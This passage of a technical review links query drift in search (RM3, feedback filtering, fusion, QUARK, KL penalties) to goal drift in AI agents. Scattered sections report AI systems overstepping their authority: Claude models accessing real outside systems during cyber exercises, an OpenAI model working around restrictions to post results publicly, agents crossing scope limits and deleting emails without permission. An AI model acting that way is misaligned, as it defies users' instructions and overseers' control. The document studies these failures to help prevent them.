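The agents departed from their original plans. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that followed its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% by the last quarter, though all its operations still served the task. Bai and colleagues count the unplanned work as adaptation because most of it was on features approved after the agent wrote its plan. Scoring agents on whether they stick to their first plan would have wrongly counted this work as drift.

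The test didn't put agents under outside pressure or have them continue a weaker model's transcript, so it doesn't show that inherited drift has gone away. It also checked only whether each operation served the task, not whether the operation worked. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on tests of the games' code, at 59.8 and 59.4 out of 100. But human players preferred GPT-6 Astra's games, which had an expected win rate of 69% against an average opponent, compared with 26% for Kimi K3's.

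Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging on checks that never displayed the game, while GPT-6 Astra mostly built and ran it. Kimi K3 may have used a poor proxy for progress while still pursuing the assigned goal, which would not be drift. The two agents also differed in other ways, so debugging may not explain the whole gap between them.

Other recent tests look at agents that exceed their authority but may still be pursuing the goal they were given. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) calls an agent overeager when its actions go materially beyond what a reasonable user would understand they had authorized.

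Some of this behaviour comes from vague requests. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents each worked on 128 requests. Depending on the agent, 13 to 54 of these led to changes outside the intended scope. None did after the researchers added a statement of what the agent could change.

Agents are less likely to respect a stated limit when it blocks their goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents security-testing tasks with explicit boundaries. When the only way to succeed was to cross the boundary, agents crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Models with very similar capability scores differed significantly in how well they respected the limits.

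### Incidents that companies reported in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access and did not say which systems the models could target. But a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

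Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. It did find that they pursued the task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the systems were real. This is over-persistence rather than goal drift, because the models kept to the assigned goal when they should have stopped.

Part of Anthropic's analysis resembles the mechanism of query drift. The investigators showed separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the same evidence without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real than the model had been during the incident. The history seems to have affected how the model interpreted new information, although the error was in its account of the situation, not in its goal. Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

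OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident closer to query drift. An internal model working on a public benchmark was told to share its results only on an internal channel. The benchmark's published instructions asked participants to submit results publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked public submission.

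Text the model came across during the task had displaced part of its user's request, much as a feedback document can displace a user's words in a query. But the model's goal of doing well on the benchmark never changed, and working around the restrictions was over-persistence. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them on this helped them stay aligned for longer. OpenAI does not say whether this model had forgotten the instruction about where to post or still had it available and followed the benchmark's rules anyway.

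## Filtering the evidence that can change a query or a goal

At the 2003 workshop, deleting the nonrelevant feedback documents removed the decline that came with using more feedback documents. An obvious remedy for query drift is therefore to check the documents before they can change the query. This changes only the input to the rewriting formula. The check is difficult in a live search, where there are no relevance judgements.

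### Covering several aspects of the query

Mitra and colleagues designed their filter around a common cause of bad feedback. A search for "economic impact of recycling tires" can rank documents highly that say a lot about recycling and nothing about tires. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the typed query and retrieve more documents than the feedback step needs.
2. Rescore these documents, rewarding those that cover several independent aspects of the query.
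3. Keep the highest-scoring ones as feedback documents.
4. Expand the query from them and search again.

In one version, people wrote a filter for each query that set out what a good document should mention. The automatic version treats the query's words as its aspects. Simply adding up the matching words would overrate some documents, because certain words tend to occur together. A document that contains "impact" may well contain "economic" too, so finding both is only slightly better evidence than finding one. The score allows for this:

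score(D) = idf(t₁) + Σ idf(tᵢ) × min(1 − P(tᵢ|tⱼ)), summed over i = 2 to m, taking the minimum over all j < i.

Here t₁ to tₘ are the query words that occur in document D, from rarest to most common. A word's idf (inverse document frequency) is a weight that is higher for rarer words. P(tᵢ|tⱼ) is the share of documents containing tⱼ that also contain tᵢ, estimated from the documents the first search retrieved. The rarest word counts in full, and each later word counts for less if an earlier one predicts it.

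Suppose "tires" has an idf of 5, "recycling" 4, "impact" 3 and "economic" 2 (these numbers are invented). One document contains "recycling", "impact" and "economic", and another contains "tires" and "recycling", so each has a total idf of 9. Suppose also that 80% of the documents with "impact" contain "economic", and that the corresponding probability for every other pair of words is 40%. The first document then scores 4 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.2, and the document about tires moves ahead of it with 5 + 4 × 0.6 = 7.4.

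Blind expansion made the results worse for 64 queries, compared with 43 for the hand-written filters and 50 for the automatic method. The hand-written filters raised average precision by 7% to 22% over blind expansion, and the automatic method raised it by 6% to 13%. The automatic method therefore achieved a good part of the hand-written filters' improvement, but even those filters left two-thirds as many damaged queries as blind expansion. A perfect filter would probably still leave some damage, since relevant documents can also cause drift.

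The automatic method also favours documents that already use the searcher's words, but expansion is meant to find ones that don't. Albishre found that relevant documents in BM25's top ten contained 76% of the query's words on average, compared with 60% for those ranked 51 to 100. A filter that looks for query words will tend to reject the lower-ranked relevant documents, which may contain the most new vocabulary.

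### Using a language model as the filter

A language model can recognize a relevant document even when it uses different words from the query. Otero and Parapar used Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, to classify each of the top k documents as relevant to the query or not. They then applied RM3 only to the documents classified as relevant. All the words added to the query still came from real documents, so the model could misclassify a document but couldn't add words of its own.

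The filter raised average precision over blind RM3 on all four test collections, but only slightly on three of them. MonoT5, a model trained to judge relevance, did better as a filter on three of the four. On DL-20, MonoT5 scored 0.426 when it only reordered the initial results, without any query rewriting, and 0.394 when it filtered documents for RM3. Its training data came from the same source as DL-20, which may be why it did so well there. If a filter is this good at recognizing relevant documents, it may be better to show the user its ranking than to rewrite the query.

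Jedidi tested a larger model, Qwen3-14B, which graded the top ten documents from 0 to 3. The system kept those that shared the highest grade, up to eight. These are the average scores over the 13 search tasks, on the same 100-point scale.

| Retriever and formula | No feedback | Blind feedback | Filtered feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with RM3 | 36.5 | 38.7 | 43.3 |
| BM25 with Rocchio | 36.5 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
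| Contriever with Rocchio | 30.4 | 28.5 | 35.6 |
| Stronger Contriever with Rocchio | 40.4 | 36.7 | 42.5 |

Filtering turned the average loss into a gain for both versions of Contriever. With BM25 and Rocchio's update, blind feedback had lowered the score on six tasks, but filtered feedback raised it on all 13. The system still uses blind feedback if the first search fails completely and the model grades every document 0, because the rule for choosing documents keeps all those that share the highest grade. These are the queries that blind feedback is most likely to harm.

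### Better documents or better weights

Albishre argues that choosing better feedback documents matters more than refining the formulas that weight feedback words, which researchers have done for decades. The evidence is an oracle experiment on 97 queries. Ordinary feedback takes BM25's top ten documents, while the oracle uses human judgements to pick the ten most relevant from BM25's top 100. On average, 57% of the ordinary feedback documents were relevant, compared with 90% of the oracle's. The gap was similar for sets of 3, 5 and 20 documents.

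This shows that better feedback documents are often available further down the list, but not how much they would improve a search, because the experiment never expanded a query with them. It also didn't test different weighting formulas. The conclusion about weighting rests on comparing a gain in the precision of the feedback set with gains in retrieval scores from other papers, and these are different quantities.

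Another of the paper's main findings is that 79% of the relevant documents in BM25's top 100 ranked below the top ten. This is less striking than it looks, because the 97 queries had 2,649 relevant documents in their top 100s and only 970 places in their top tens. Even a perfect ranking would have left 63% of those documents outside the top ten.

Jedidi's results provide the missing comparison, and they mostly support Albishre. With BM25, switching between RM3 and Rocchio changed the average score by 1.4 points for blind feedback and 0.3 for filtered feedback, while filtering added 4.6 or 5.7 points, depending on the method. Scores also kept rising as the model graded more documents further down the list, although the system still used no more than eight of them.

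Weights matter more when the language model writes the feedback text. For generated passages with Contriever, replacing a simple average with Rocchio's update raised the score from 32.7 to 37.1. With BM25, generated passages scored 1.5 points higher than filtered documents when the filter was given only ten candidates, but lower when it was given more than about 40.

### What the filter compares documents with

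A filter can't judge relevance against the information need itself, so it needs a substitute, and the worst one is the query that the system has just rewritten. In the tire-recycling example, the two documents about plastic had a mean score of 0.87 against the query after one round, while the relevant document scored 0.38. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the documents that caused the drift and reject the one that could correct it. As a precaution, Kurland and colleagues kept only the documents that scored highest against the rewritten query after each round, and this made their results worse.

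Going back to the typed query is safer, but a filter that repeats the original match score adds no information. That score ranked the relevant document last against the typed query too. Mitra and colleagues' rule would rank it first because it is the only document that contains both "recycling" and "tires".

The typed query may also contain too little information. Otero and Parapar tested this by giving Llama the narrative for each topic, a passage that defines relevance for human assessors. RM3 still received only the short query. The last column shows the share of the gap between blind and oracle feedback that each filter closed, as a range across the three collections.

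| Feedback documents | AP88–89 | ROBUST04 | WT10G | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.159 | 0% |
| Llama with the short query | 0.300 | 0.214 | 0.172 | 9–18% |
| Llama with the narrative | 0.334 | 0.239 | 0.212 | 42–52% |
| Oracle | 0.385 | 0.275 | 0.283 | 100% |

The same model filtered much better when given a fuller description of the user's need. Expansion also damaged far fewer queries, though the paper gives no figures for this. The test somewhat overstates how well the method would work for real users, because the narrative contains the criteria that the assessors used to score the results, and users rarely write anything so thorough. Still, much of the filter's weakness came from an incomplete description of the need rather than an inability to judge documents.

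### Filtering what an agent reads

Agents also filter what they read, mainly to save space in their context. Many of these filters select text by its relevance to the agent's current aim. In *SWE-Pruner* (2026), a coding agent writes a question about what it currently needs, such as "How is authentication handled?", and another model removes the parts of long tool outputs that are irrelevant to that question. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes MA-RAG, a search system that keeps only the text relevant to the current subquery.

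This works well while the current aim is right. Suppose the housing-fund agent had used such a filter and asked about time limits for withdrawal after resignation. The filter would probably have removed any passages about the rights of former employees that might have revealed the mistake. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) uses the agent's internal representations, instead of a written question, to decide what to keep. It raised one model's success rate on a standard coding test by 3.8%. But a result like this shows only that the filter helps agents finish a stated task, and the agent's internal representations could reflect the same mistake as its written question.

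A filter can also work from the user's task. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trains a separate manager to edit the agent's context. In successful runs, the manager often kept a short note directly after the user's request, listing the task's requirements, the constraints still to meet and the candidates already rejected. The agent could then check a possible answer against every requirement before settling on it.

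The simplest filters ignore relevance and remove whatever is old. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's five most recent search results and replaced earlier ones with a placeholder, though the agent could reopen the pages. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 74.6% for a mid-sized model with a good retriever. Stronger models gained little, and some became less accurate. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 72.8% to 68.0% on one test. The researchers attribute such losses to the removal of evidence that a capable model would have used.

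Masking old search results leaves the agent's own reasoning and actions in place. In the trading experiments, agents seemed to copy these when they drifted, so masking would probably not have helped. Removing reasoning can lower performance. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) deleted the reasoning before summarizing the history of agents that were reproducing research papers. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while two other models' scores did not fall.

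Agents can lose track of their task even when their goal hasn't changed. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), agents had to itemize amounts until the totals matched. With pruning alone, they succeeded 79.0% of the time, and some stopped early because they no longer knew how much they had done. Adding a short progress summary raised the success rate to 91.6%.

### Starting again from a clean context

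A more drastic remedy is to discard the history. Arike and colleagues' test with an empty history gives some reason to expect this to work, and it would also remove the kind of transcript from which Menon and colleagues' agents inherited drift. But an agent partway through a long task needs a record of what it has already done, so the usual compromise is compaction, in which a model summarizes the history and the agent continues from the summary.

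The summary then acts as the filter, and the agent usually writes it. In *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in a video game, Kimi K3 correctly identified an objective on a rooftop. After compaction it pursued a driving objective instead, and a later summary omitted the original goal. This closely resembles query drift, since the agent's account of its task replaced the task. But this is a single case, and summaries helped other agents in the same game remember which routes they had tried.

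Larger studies show that summaries lose the user's restrictions more readily than the goal. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping or adapting the original's code. The instructions for writing summaries called for any constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a rule could not return once it was left out. Repeated query rewriting similarly kept reducing the weight of "tires".

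The steady rise may be partly due to which models reached the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.5, so the average would rise if the models that omitted more rules also compacted more often. The missing rules don't explain why agents cheated in these tests, because the cheating began before the first summary.

For the two models with the largest contexts that compacted regularly, task scores hardly changed with how often they compacted. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the context. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary lost 6% of the user's requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An evaluation that checks only the finished product could easily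 miss these losses.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents did after losing such a restriction. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary had omitted the restriction in 28 of those 30. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

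Several summarizing methods, tested on three kinds of long conversation, kept an average of only 17% of such restrictions. This looks much worse than the 81% of all the user's constraints that survived in the real coding sessions. Most of the summarizing models here were small, and the researchers inserted the restrictions into unrelated conversations, which probably made the restrictions easier to overlook. But when the researchers used restrictions that already existed in real coding tasks, no method kept more than 29%.

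Summaries can also understate recent changes. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared an agent's next actions after reading a summary with its actions after reading the full history. Recent events affected the agent's actions less when it read the summary, which is a problem if the user recently revised the goal.

Storing the user's instructions separately from the summary avoids some of this loss. *RECAP* (2026) describes a restart that keeps the original task prompt in full and adds the summary and the agent's latest step. This preserves rules in the first message, but the user's later instructions survive only if the summary includes them. Wang and colleagues used a small model to keep a separate list of the user's restrictions, which the system added to each summary. The model read only the user's messages, so a drifting agent could not influence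 the list. The list preserved 90% to 95% of the restrictions, and compliance on a two-choice test rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

Preserving a restriction does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. When the researchers restated the rule after compaction in the email experiment, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions.

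## Keeping the original request in the objective

A filter controls which documents can change a query. An anchor is a term or rule that keeps the original request in effect as the working query or plan changes, which limits how far even a bad document can move the search. Anchors are easy to use in a live search because, unlike filters, they don't require knowing which documents are relevant.

### Mixing the typed query with the feedback

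RM3 is an anchored version of Lavrenko and Croft's relevance model. Researchers usually credit it to Abdul Jaleel, Allan and colleagues (2004), in *UMass at TREC 2004*. It gives each word w the weight

P_RM3(w) = λ × P(w|q) + (1 − λ) × P(w|R),

where P(w|q) is the share of the typed query's words that are w, and P(w|R) is the relevance model's estimate from the feedback documents. When λ is 1, the query doesn't change. When λ is 0, the typed query affects the result only through the documents it retrieved. Benham, Culpepper and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Effective Query Variant Generation*, put λ on the feedback instead, so a high λ can mean a strong anchor in one paper and a weak one in another.

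For the query "Rats in Space", Lavrenko and Croft's method gave 0.062 to "rat", 0.030 to "space" and 0.020 to "shuttle". If "in" is ignored, the typed query gives 0.5 to each of its other two words. With λ at 0.5, the mixture gives 0.281 to "rat", 0.265 to "space" and 0.010 to "shuttle". Mixing raises the weight of "rat" from about three times that of "shuttle" to 28 times. An even split strongly favours the typed words because the feedback model spreads its half over many words. Systems usually keep only the most probable feedback words and rescale their weights, which narrows the gap.

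RM3 also limits drift, because each typed word keeps at least λ times its original weight, whatever the feedback documents contain. The KL divergence from the typed query to the mixture therefore can't exceed log(1/λ), which is 0.69 when λ is 0.5.

On a collection of news articles, Benham and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.263 for BM25 alone and 0.306 for RM3. They chose λ on some queries and tested it on others. They don't report results for the relevance model without its anchor, so the gain shows the value of anchored feedback as a whole, but not how much the anchor contributes.

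### The tire example with an anchor

In the tire-recycling example, each round started from the previous round's query. Suppose the system instead starts each round from the query the user typed and adds the new feedback to that. The first round is the same, and the query's cosine with the need falls from 0.82 to 0.73. In the second round, the same two documents about plastic rank first, so the system builds the same query again and the cosine stays at 0.73. When each round started from the previous round's query, the cosine fell to 0.62 in the second round and would have continued towards 0.47.

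The typed query gets whatever weight the feedback doesn't, so a lower feedback weight keeps the updated query closer to what the user typed. The table shows the query's cosine with the need after one round of feedback, first from the two documents about plastic and then from the relevant document.

| Feedback weight | Feedback about plastic | Relevant feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
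| 0.5 | 0.73 | Over 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

A live system can't determine which column applies, so it needs a weight that is tolerable in both. A weight of 0.25 gives up some of the possible gain but makes the possible loss much smaller. Even when the feedback is relevant, dropping the typed query is worse than weighting the two equally, because the relevant document puts too much weight on "rubber".

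Anchoring limits the drift here but doesn't undo it. The system feeds back the same wrong documents in every round, so the cosine never returns to 0.82. Even a small change in the query can rank a wrong document above the relevant one. With a feedback weight of 0.25, the document about plastic bottles scores 0.50 and the relevant document 0.42, although the relevant one scored higher against the typed query. The relevant document stays ahead only if the feedback weight is below about 0.15.

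### Combining two lists of results

Zighelnic and Kurland (2008), in *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion*, anchor the results instead of the query. Their system searches with both the typed query q₀ and the expanded query q₁, then combines the two lists. One rule is interpolation:

score(d) = λ × s(d, q₀) + (1 − λ) × s(d, q₁),

where s is a document's normalized match score, or 0 if it isn't in that list. Another, called CombMNZ, is

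score(d) = n(d) × [s(d, q₀) + s(d, q₁)],

where n(d) is the number of lists that contain the document. Suppose one document scores 0.3 in both lists and another scores 0.9 in the expanded list only. CombMNZ gives them 1.2 and 0.9, so the document that both queries found comes first. Interpolation with λ at 0.5 gives them 0.3 and 0.45, which reverses the order.

If the match score is a sum of products of word weights, interpolating every document's scores from the two queries gives the same ranking as mixing the queries themselves. In practice the rankings differ because systems rescale the scores and combine only the top results from each list.

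Zighelnic and Kurland report that fusion did significantly better than the original query alone and was more robust than the expanded query. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating Query-Drift Problem from a Novel Perspective of Photon Polarization*, tested both rules again and added one that multiplies the scores:

score(d) = s(d, q₀) × s(d, q₁)^(1/η).

They reached it by treating the two queries like two polarizing filters that a photon has to pass through. The table gives average precision on four collections and, in brackets, the share of queries that did worse than with the typed query alone.

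| Method | WSJ87–92 | AP88–89 | ROBUST 2004 | WT10G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed query | 0.313 | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.202 |
| Expanded query | 0.378 (22%) | 0.397 (28%) | 0.328 (44%) | 0.217 (46%) |
| CombMNZ | 0.358 (10%) | 0.354 (12%) | 0.326 (19%) | 0.233 (26%) |
| Interpolation | 0.388 (14%) | 0.395 (16%) | 0.345 (29%) | 0.244 (30%) |
| Product, η = 0.1 | 0.390 (16%) | 0.392 (18%) | 0.349 (30%) | 0.246 (30%) |

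CombMNZ roughly halved the share of damaged queries, but on AP88–89 it lost almost half of the average gain from expansion. Interpolation kept nearly all of that gain but damaged slightly more queries than CombMNZ. On WT10G, where blind feedback helped least, every kind of fusion did better than either query alone.

Zhang and colleagues chose the best λ for each collection using the same queries they report results for, which makes interpolation look better than it would on new queries. Three of the four collections had only 50 queries, so a fall from 22% to 14% means four fewer damaged queries. The expanded query was an unanchored relevance model with 100 words, so the test doesn't show whether fusion improves on RM3.

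The fallback search in *Fishing for Answers* ran the user's exact words alongside the agent's first query. This is a loose form of fusion in which a language model reads both sets of results and combines them.

### What a strong anchor costs

The typed query is itself a proxy for the information need. Keeping it in the objective can reduce the error that comes from replacing it, but not the error that comes from its own mismatch with the need. If the user typed "aircraft" and the best documents say "plane", giving the original query a lot of weight keeps those documents near the bottom of the list.

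Kurland and colleagues tested a strict anchor to the original query. Their system used several rounds of feedback to choose a set of documents, then ordered that set only by how well each document matched the original query. Depending on the collection, this improved average precision over a single ordinary search by only 55% to 67% as much as mixing the original match with the final feedback score did. The strict anchor did worse because it discarded the information from feedback about how to order the documents.

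They also compared mixing in the original match after every round with doing so only at the end. The results were 0.243 and 0.245 on the first collection and identical on the other two. Recall was also identical on those two collections, so the timing might not matter, or the best runs may have been too short for the methods to differ.

Other people's queries for the same need show how much one typed query can miss. Benham and colleagues had a set of 3,151 queries, averaging about five words each, that eight people had written for known topics. Fusing the results of these queries gave an average precision of 0.341, compared with 0.306 for RM3 and 0.263 for BM25 with a single query. The best of their automatic methods, which took expansion words from three outside collections, reached 0.325. The eight people may have known more about each topic than its short query contained, which would give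 their queries an advantage over the automatic methods. Even so, the results suggest that keeping a search close to one person's first wording makes it less effective.

### The query as noisy evidence

Lyu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *QUARK*, build this problem into their method. They assume that the user has a target document in mind and that the query is a distorted recollection of it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given document is the target is

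P(target | query) ∝ P(query | target) × P(target).

Nobody knows P(query | target), the probability that someone who wants this document would type this query. QUARK therefore asks a language model for several guesses at what the user could have meant, five by default, and searches with each. The final score for a document d is

score(d) = α × S(q, d) + (1 − α) × max S(h, d),

where S is the match score and the maximum is over all the guesses h. A document can gain from matching any one guess, but the typed query keeps a fixed share α. Without that share, a wrong guess that happens to match some documents very well could take over the ranking, which the researchers call hypothesis hijacking.

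They tested this on about 2.2 million lines of Chinese song lyrics. A language model distorted 5,000 lines mildly, moderately or severely to imitate imperfect memory, and the system had to find the original line. These are the results for BM25 on moderately distorted queries.

| Method | Correct line ranked first |
|---|---|
| Typed query only | 54.8% |
| Median of all scores, no anchor | 33.8% |
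| Mean of all scores, no anchor | 43.3% |
| Highest of all scores, no anchor | 53.0% |
| QUARK, α = 0.8 | 57.5% |

All the unanchored methods did worse than leaving the query alone, even though each included the typed query's own score. Giving the typed query a privileged share helped, and one guess worked about as well as five.

The best anchor strength, α, depended on the retriever and on how distorted the query was. With BM25, the best α was 0.9 for mildly distorted queries, 0.8 for moderate ones and 0.2 for severe ones, so the original query needed less weight when it was more distorted. This pattern didn't hold for the two retrievers that used learned vectors. The better of them did best with α at 0.95 or higher at every level of distortion, and QUARK hardly improved its results. A live system also can't measure how distorted a query is, because that requires knowing the target. Lyu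 and colleagues suggest a fixed α between 0.7 and 0.9.

The claim that QUARK never makes results worse is weaker than it sounds. For each setting, the paper reports the best result over many values of α, up to 0.99, where the method is almost the same as an ordinary search. The same language model also produced both the distortions and the guesses, which may have made the guesses unusually good. The method did improve results on real queries, though. On a set of scientific claims, it raised the share of BM25 searches with a relevant document in first place from 52.3% to 57.3%.

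The probability theory also explains less of the method than it appears to. The researchers describe the final score as similar to a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples. But the plain average did much worse than the maximum, and Bayes' rule doesn't produce the extra weight α on the typed query. The theory explains why a system should doubt the query, while the extra weight is a practical safeguard against the system's own guesses.

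### Doubting a stated reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes the same view of reward functions. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and the agent later meets others. The paper proposes that the agent treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had considered.

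Their method has an explicit model of how designers choose rewards:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × U),

where U is the true reward, on average, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment. The constant β is higher for a designer who rarely makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Two rewards that would have led to the same good behaviour in training are equally good explanations of what the designer wrote, even if they disagree about everything else.

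In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target while keeping off the grass. The training maps contained dirt and grass. The test maps were also 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten to mention. An agent that takes the stated reward literally may drive through the lava. Any penalty for lava would have fitted the training maps equally well, so the inferring agent treats the penalty as uncertain. It samples possible true rewards and chooses the route whose worst outcome across them is least bad. Robots using this method entered the lava less often than literal ones, even when they had no sensor category for lava. The advantage shrank when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into one of the familiar types, since it could misclassify lava as the target.

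Inverse reward design and QUARK both use Bayes' rule to infer a hidden intention from an imperfect request. QUARK gives the typed query the same weight everywhere, whereas inverse reward design relies on the stated reward in familiar situations and acts cautiously elsewhere. In the copper search, the user who typed "copper mines" may not have known that Chile would dominate the results, so the query is no evidence that they want Chile. A cautious system would leave "Chile" out of the query and show documents from several countries.

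Even the cautious agent needs a reference point against which its planner can compare each route. In preliminary tests, the best reference was the average behaviour that the stated reward had produced in training. This also anchors the agent, but to the behaviour the designer had expected to see rather than to the literal reward.

The method has a drawback similar to that of a strong anchor, since the robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. It also assumes that the true reward is among the possibilities the agent considers, and the tests used small grids and simple linear rewards. A real assistant would have to consider far more ways a request might be incomplete.

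### Holding a model near its starting point

The best-known anchor in the training of language models is the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the training objective as

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference model, usually the same model before this training. Without the penalty, the best policy is to produce only the response with the highest reward, every time. If the reward is a flawed proxy, that response may be one that exploits the flaw. The constant β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference.

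The model that maximizes this objective gives each response x the probability

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives response A 90% of the time, with reward 0, and response B 10% of the time, with reward 1. If β is 1, the trained model gives B 23% of the time. If β is 0.25, it gives B 86% of the time. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

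This formula is the same as the product rule for combining search results. Let the typed query's normalized scores be the reference probabilities, and let the reward be the logarithm of a document's score for the expanded query. The optimum is then

s(d, q₀) × s(d, q₁)^(1/β),

up to the scaling constant, which is the product rule with η equal to β. In both cases, a strong preference from the new source can outweigh a weak one from the original, but it can't revive anything to which the original gave zero. A document missing from the typed query's list stays out, however well it matches the expanded query.

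RM3 shares only the general idea. It adds the two models together instead of multiplying them, so it can introduce words that the typed query doesn't contain, which is the purpose of expansion. The usual KL penalty would rule out those words, because the divergence from the typed query is infinite if the new query includes any of them. RM3 also guarantees the typed words a minimum share of the weight, while a large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty. Some retrieval methods impose a minimum directly by allowing only expansions that give the user's words enough weight.

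RM3 keeps a search close to what the user typed, while the KL penalty keeps a model's replies close to those of an earlier version. If the earlier version already treated the housing-fund question as one about withdrawal limits, the penalty would favour the same mistake. The penalty also applies during training, so it doesn't stop an agent from changing its subgoals in the middle of a task.

Such a penalty can still prevent serious harm from a bad proxy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a different penalty, for departing from ordinary driving, stopped the automated cars from blocking the on-ramps. But someone has to choose the penalty's strength, β, just as with λ and α. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account gives little guidance on settings like β, so developers have to find a good value by testing.

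### Repeating the request during a task

An agent's developer can also repeat the user's request at intervals, so that it appears close to the agent's next action. This has the same purpose as RM3, but the developer can't set how much weight the model gives to the reminder or guarantee a minimum. The developer can only reword the reminder or repeat it more often.

*Drift No More?* (2025) tested reminders in rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations between agents and simulated users. Without reminders, drift settled at a roughly stable level instead of growing throughout the conversation. Reminders reduced the drift. The tire query also levels off, but only because it settles on the average of two fixed documents, and a conversation has no such fixed point. If drift in conversations does level off, the agent may need only an occasional reminder, not one before every step.

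In Wang and colleagues' email experiment, restating the user's restriction cut unauthorized deletions from 30% of sessions to 13%, which is still more than most users would accept. Arike and colleagues' strong prompt also had mixed results. It worked against outside pressure but not after a long subgoal.

Reminders should help most when the request has disappeared from the agent's context. They should help less when the agent can still see the request but no longer connects it to what it is doing. Such an agent, like several of Menon and colleagues' traders, already knows the goal, so repeating it adds no information.

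Another difficulty is that users change their minds. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned automatically graded tasks into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws parts of the request. Across 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information in the conversations increased. In a separate comparison, eight models solved significantly fewer tasks when the request changed over a conversation than when they received the same final request all at once.

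Repeating the first request would make this problem worse, because it would reinforce the parts that the user had dropped. A search engine rarely has this problem within a single search, since what the user typed stays the same even when the system rewrites the query. An agent on a long task needs a record of the request that the user can update but the agent can't change on its own. Otherwise, the record could drift along with the plan.

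When the researchers gave the models an accurate reminder of the final request, scores improved but stayed below those for the single complete request. Working out what the user now wanted was therefore only part of the problem. The old requests were still in the conversation and seem to have kept influencing the models. This fits Arike and colleagues' finding that the content of an agent's history can cause drift, and it suggests combining a reminder with a cleaner context.

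### Scoring each subgoal against the request

A reminder leaves the agent to decide what follows from the request. A stricter approach is to score every proposed subgoal before the agent acts on it. The score could take the same form as interpolation for search results:

score(subgoal) = α × (help with the request) + (1 − α) × (help with the current plan).

The formula is easy to copy from retrieval, but its first term is hard to calculate. A search system can match any document against the typed query with the same method it uses for the expanded query. There is no comparable way to measure how much a subgoal would help with a request.

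Text similarity is a poor substitute, because a similarity check would reject the useful search for Steve Nash and approve the misguided one for housing-fund withdrawal limits. A language model can judge usefulness more directly. Bai and colleagues used one to check whether samples of an agent's operations served the assigned task, but only to measure drift after the run. The same judge could block a subgoal during the run, before the agent pursued it. The reward used to train *DeepRetrieval* does keep the original request in the objective, but it requires knowing the right documents in advance.

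Scoring could be especially useful when several agents divide up a task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes teams in which each agent has its own role, and drift occurs when an agent puts its role ahead of the overall task. In one example, an agent that verifies answers gives too much weight to accepting only those that are beyond doubt. This agent performs its role well because it lets no wrong answer through, but it fails the user's request if it rejects good answers and the user never receives one.

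The judge also has to interpret the request, and may make the same mistake as the agent. A judge that also took the housing-fund question to be about withdrawals would approve every search the agent made. Otero and Parapar's language model filtered documents much better when it had a full description of the information need instead of a short query, and a judge of subgoals would probably also do better with a request that contains more of what the user wants.

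## Detecting departure and returning to the original request

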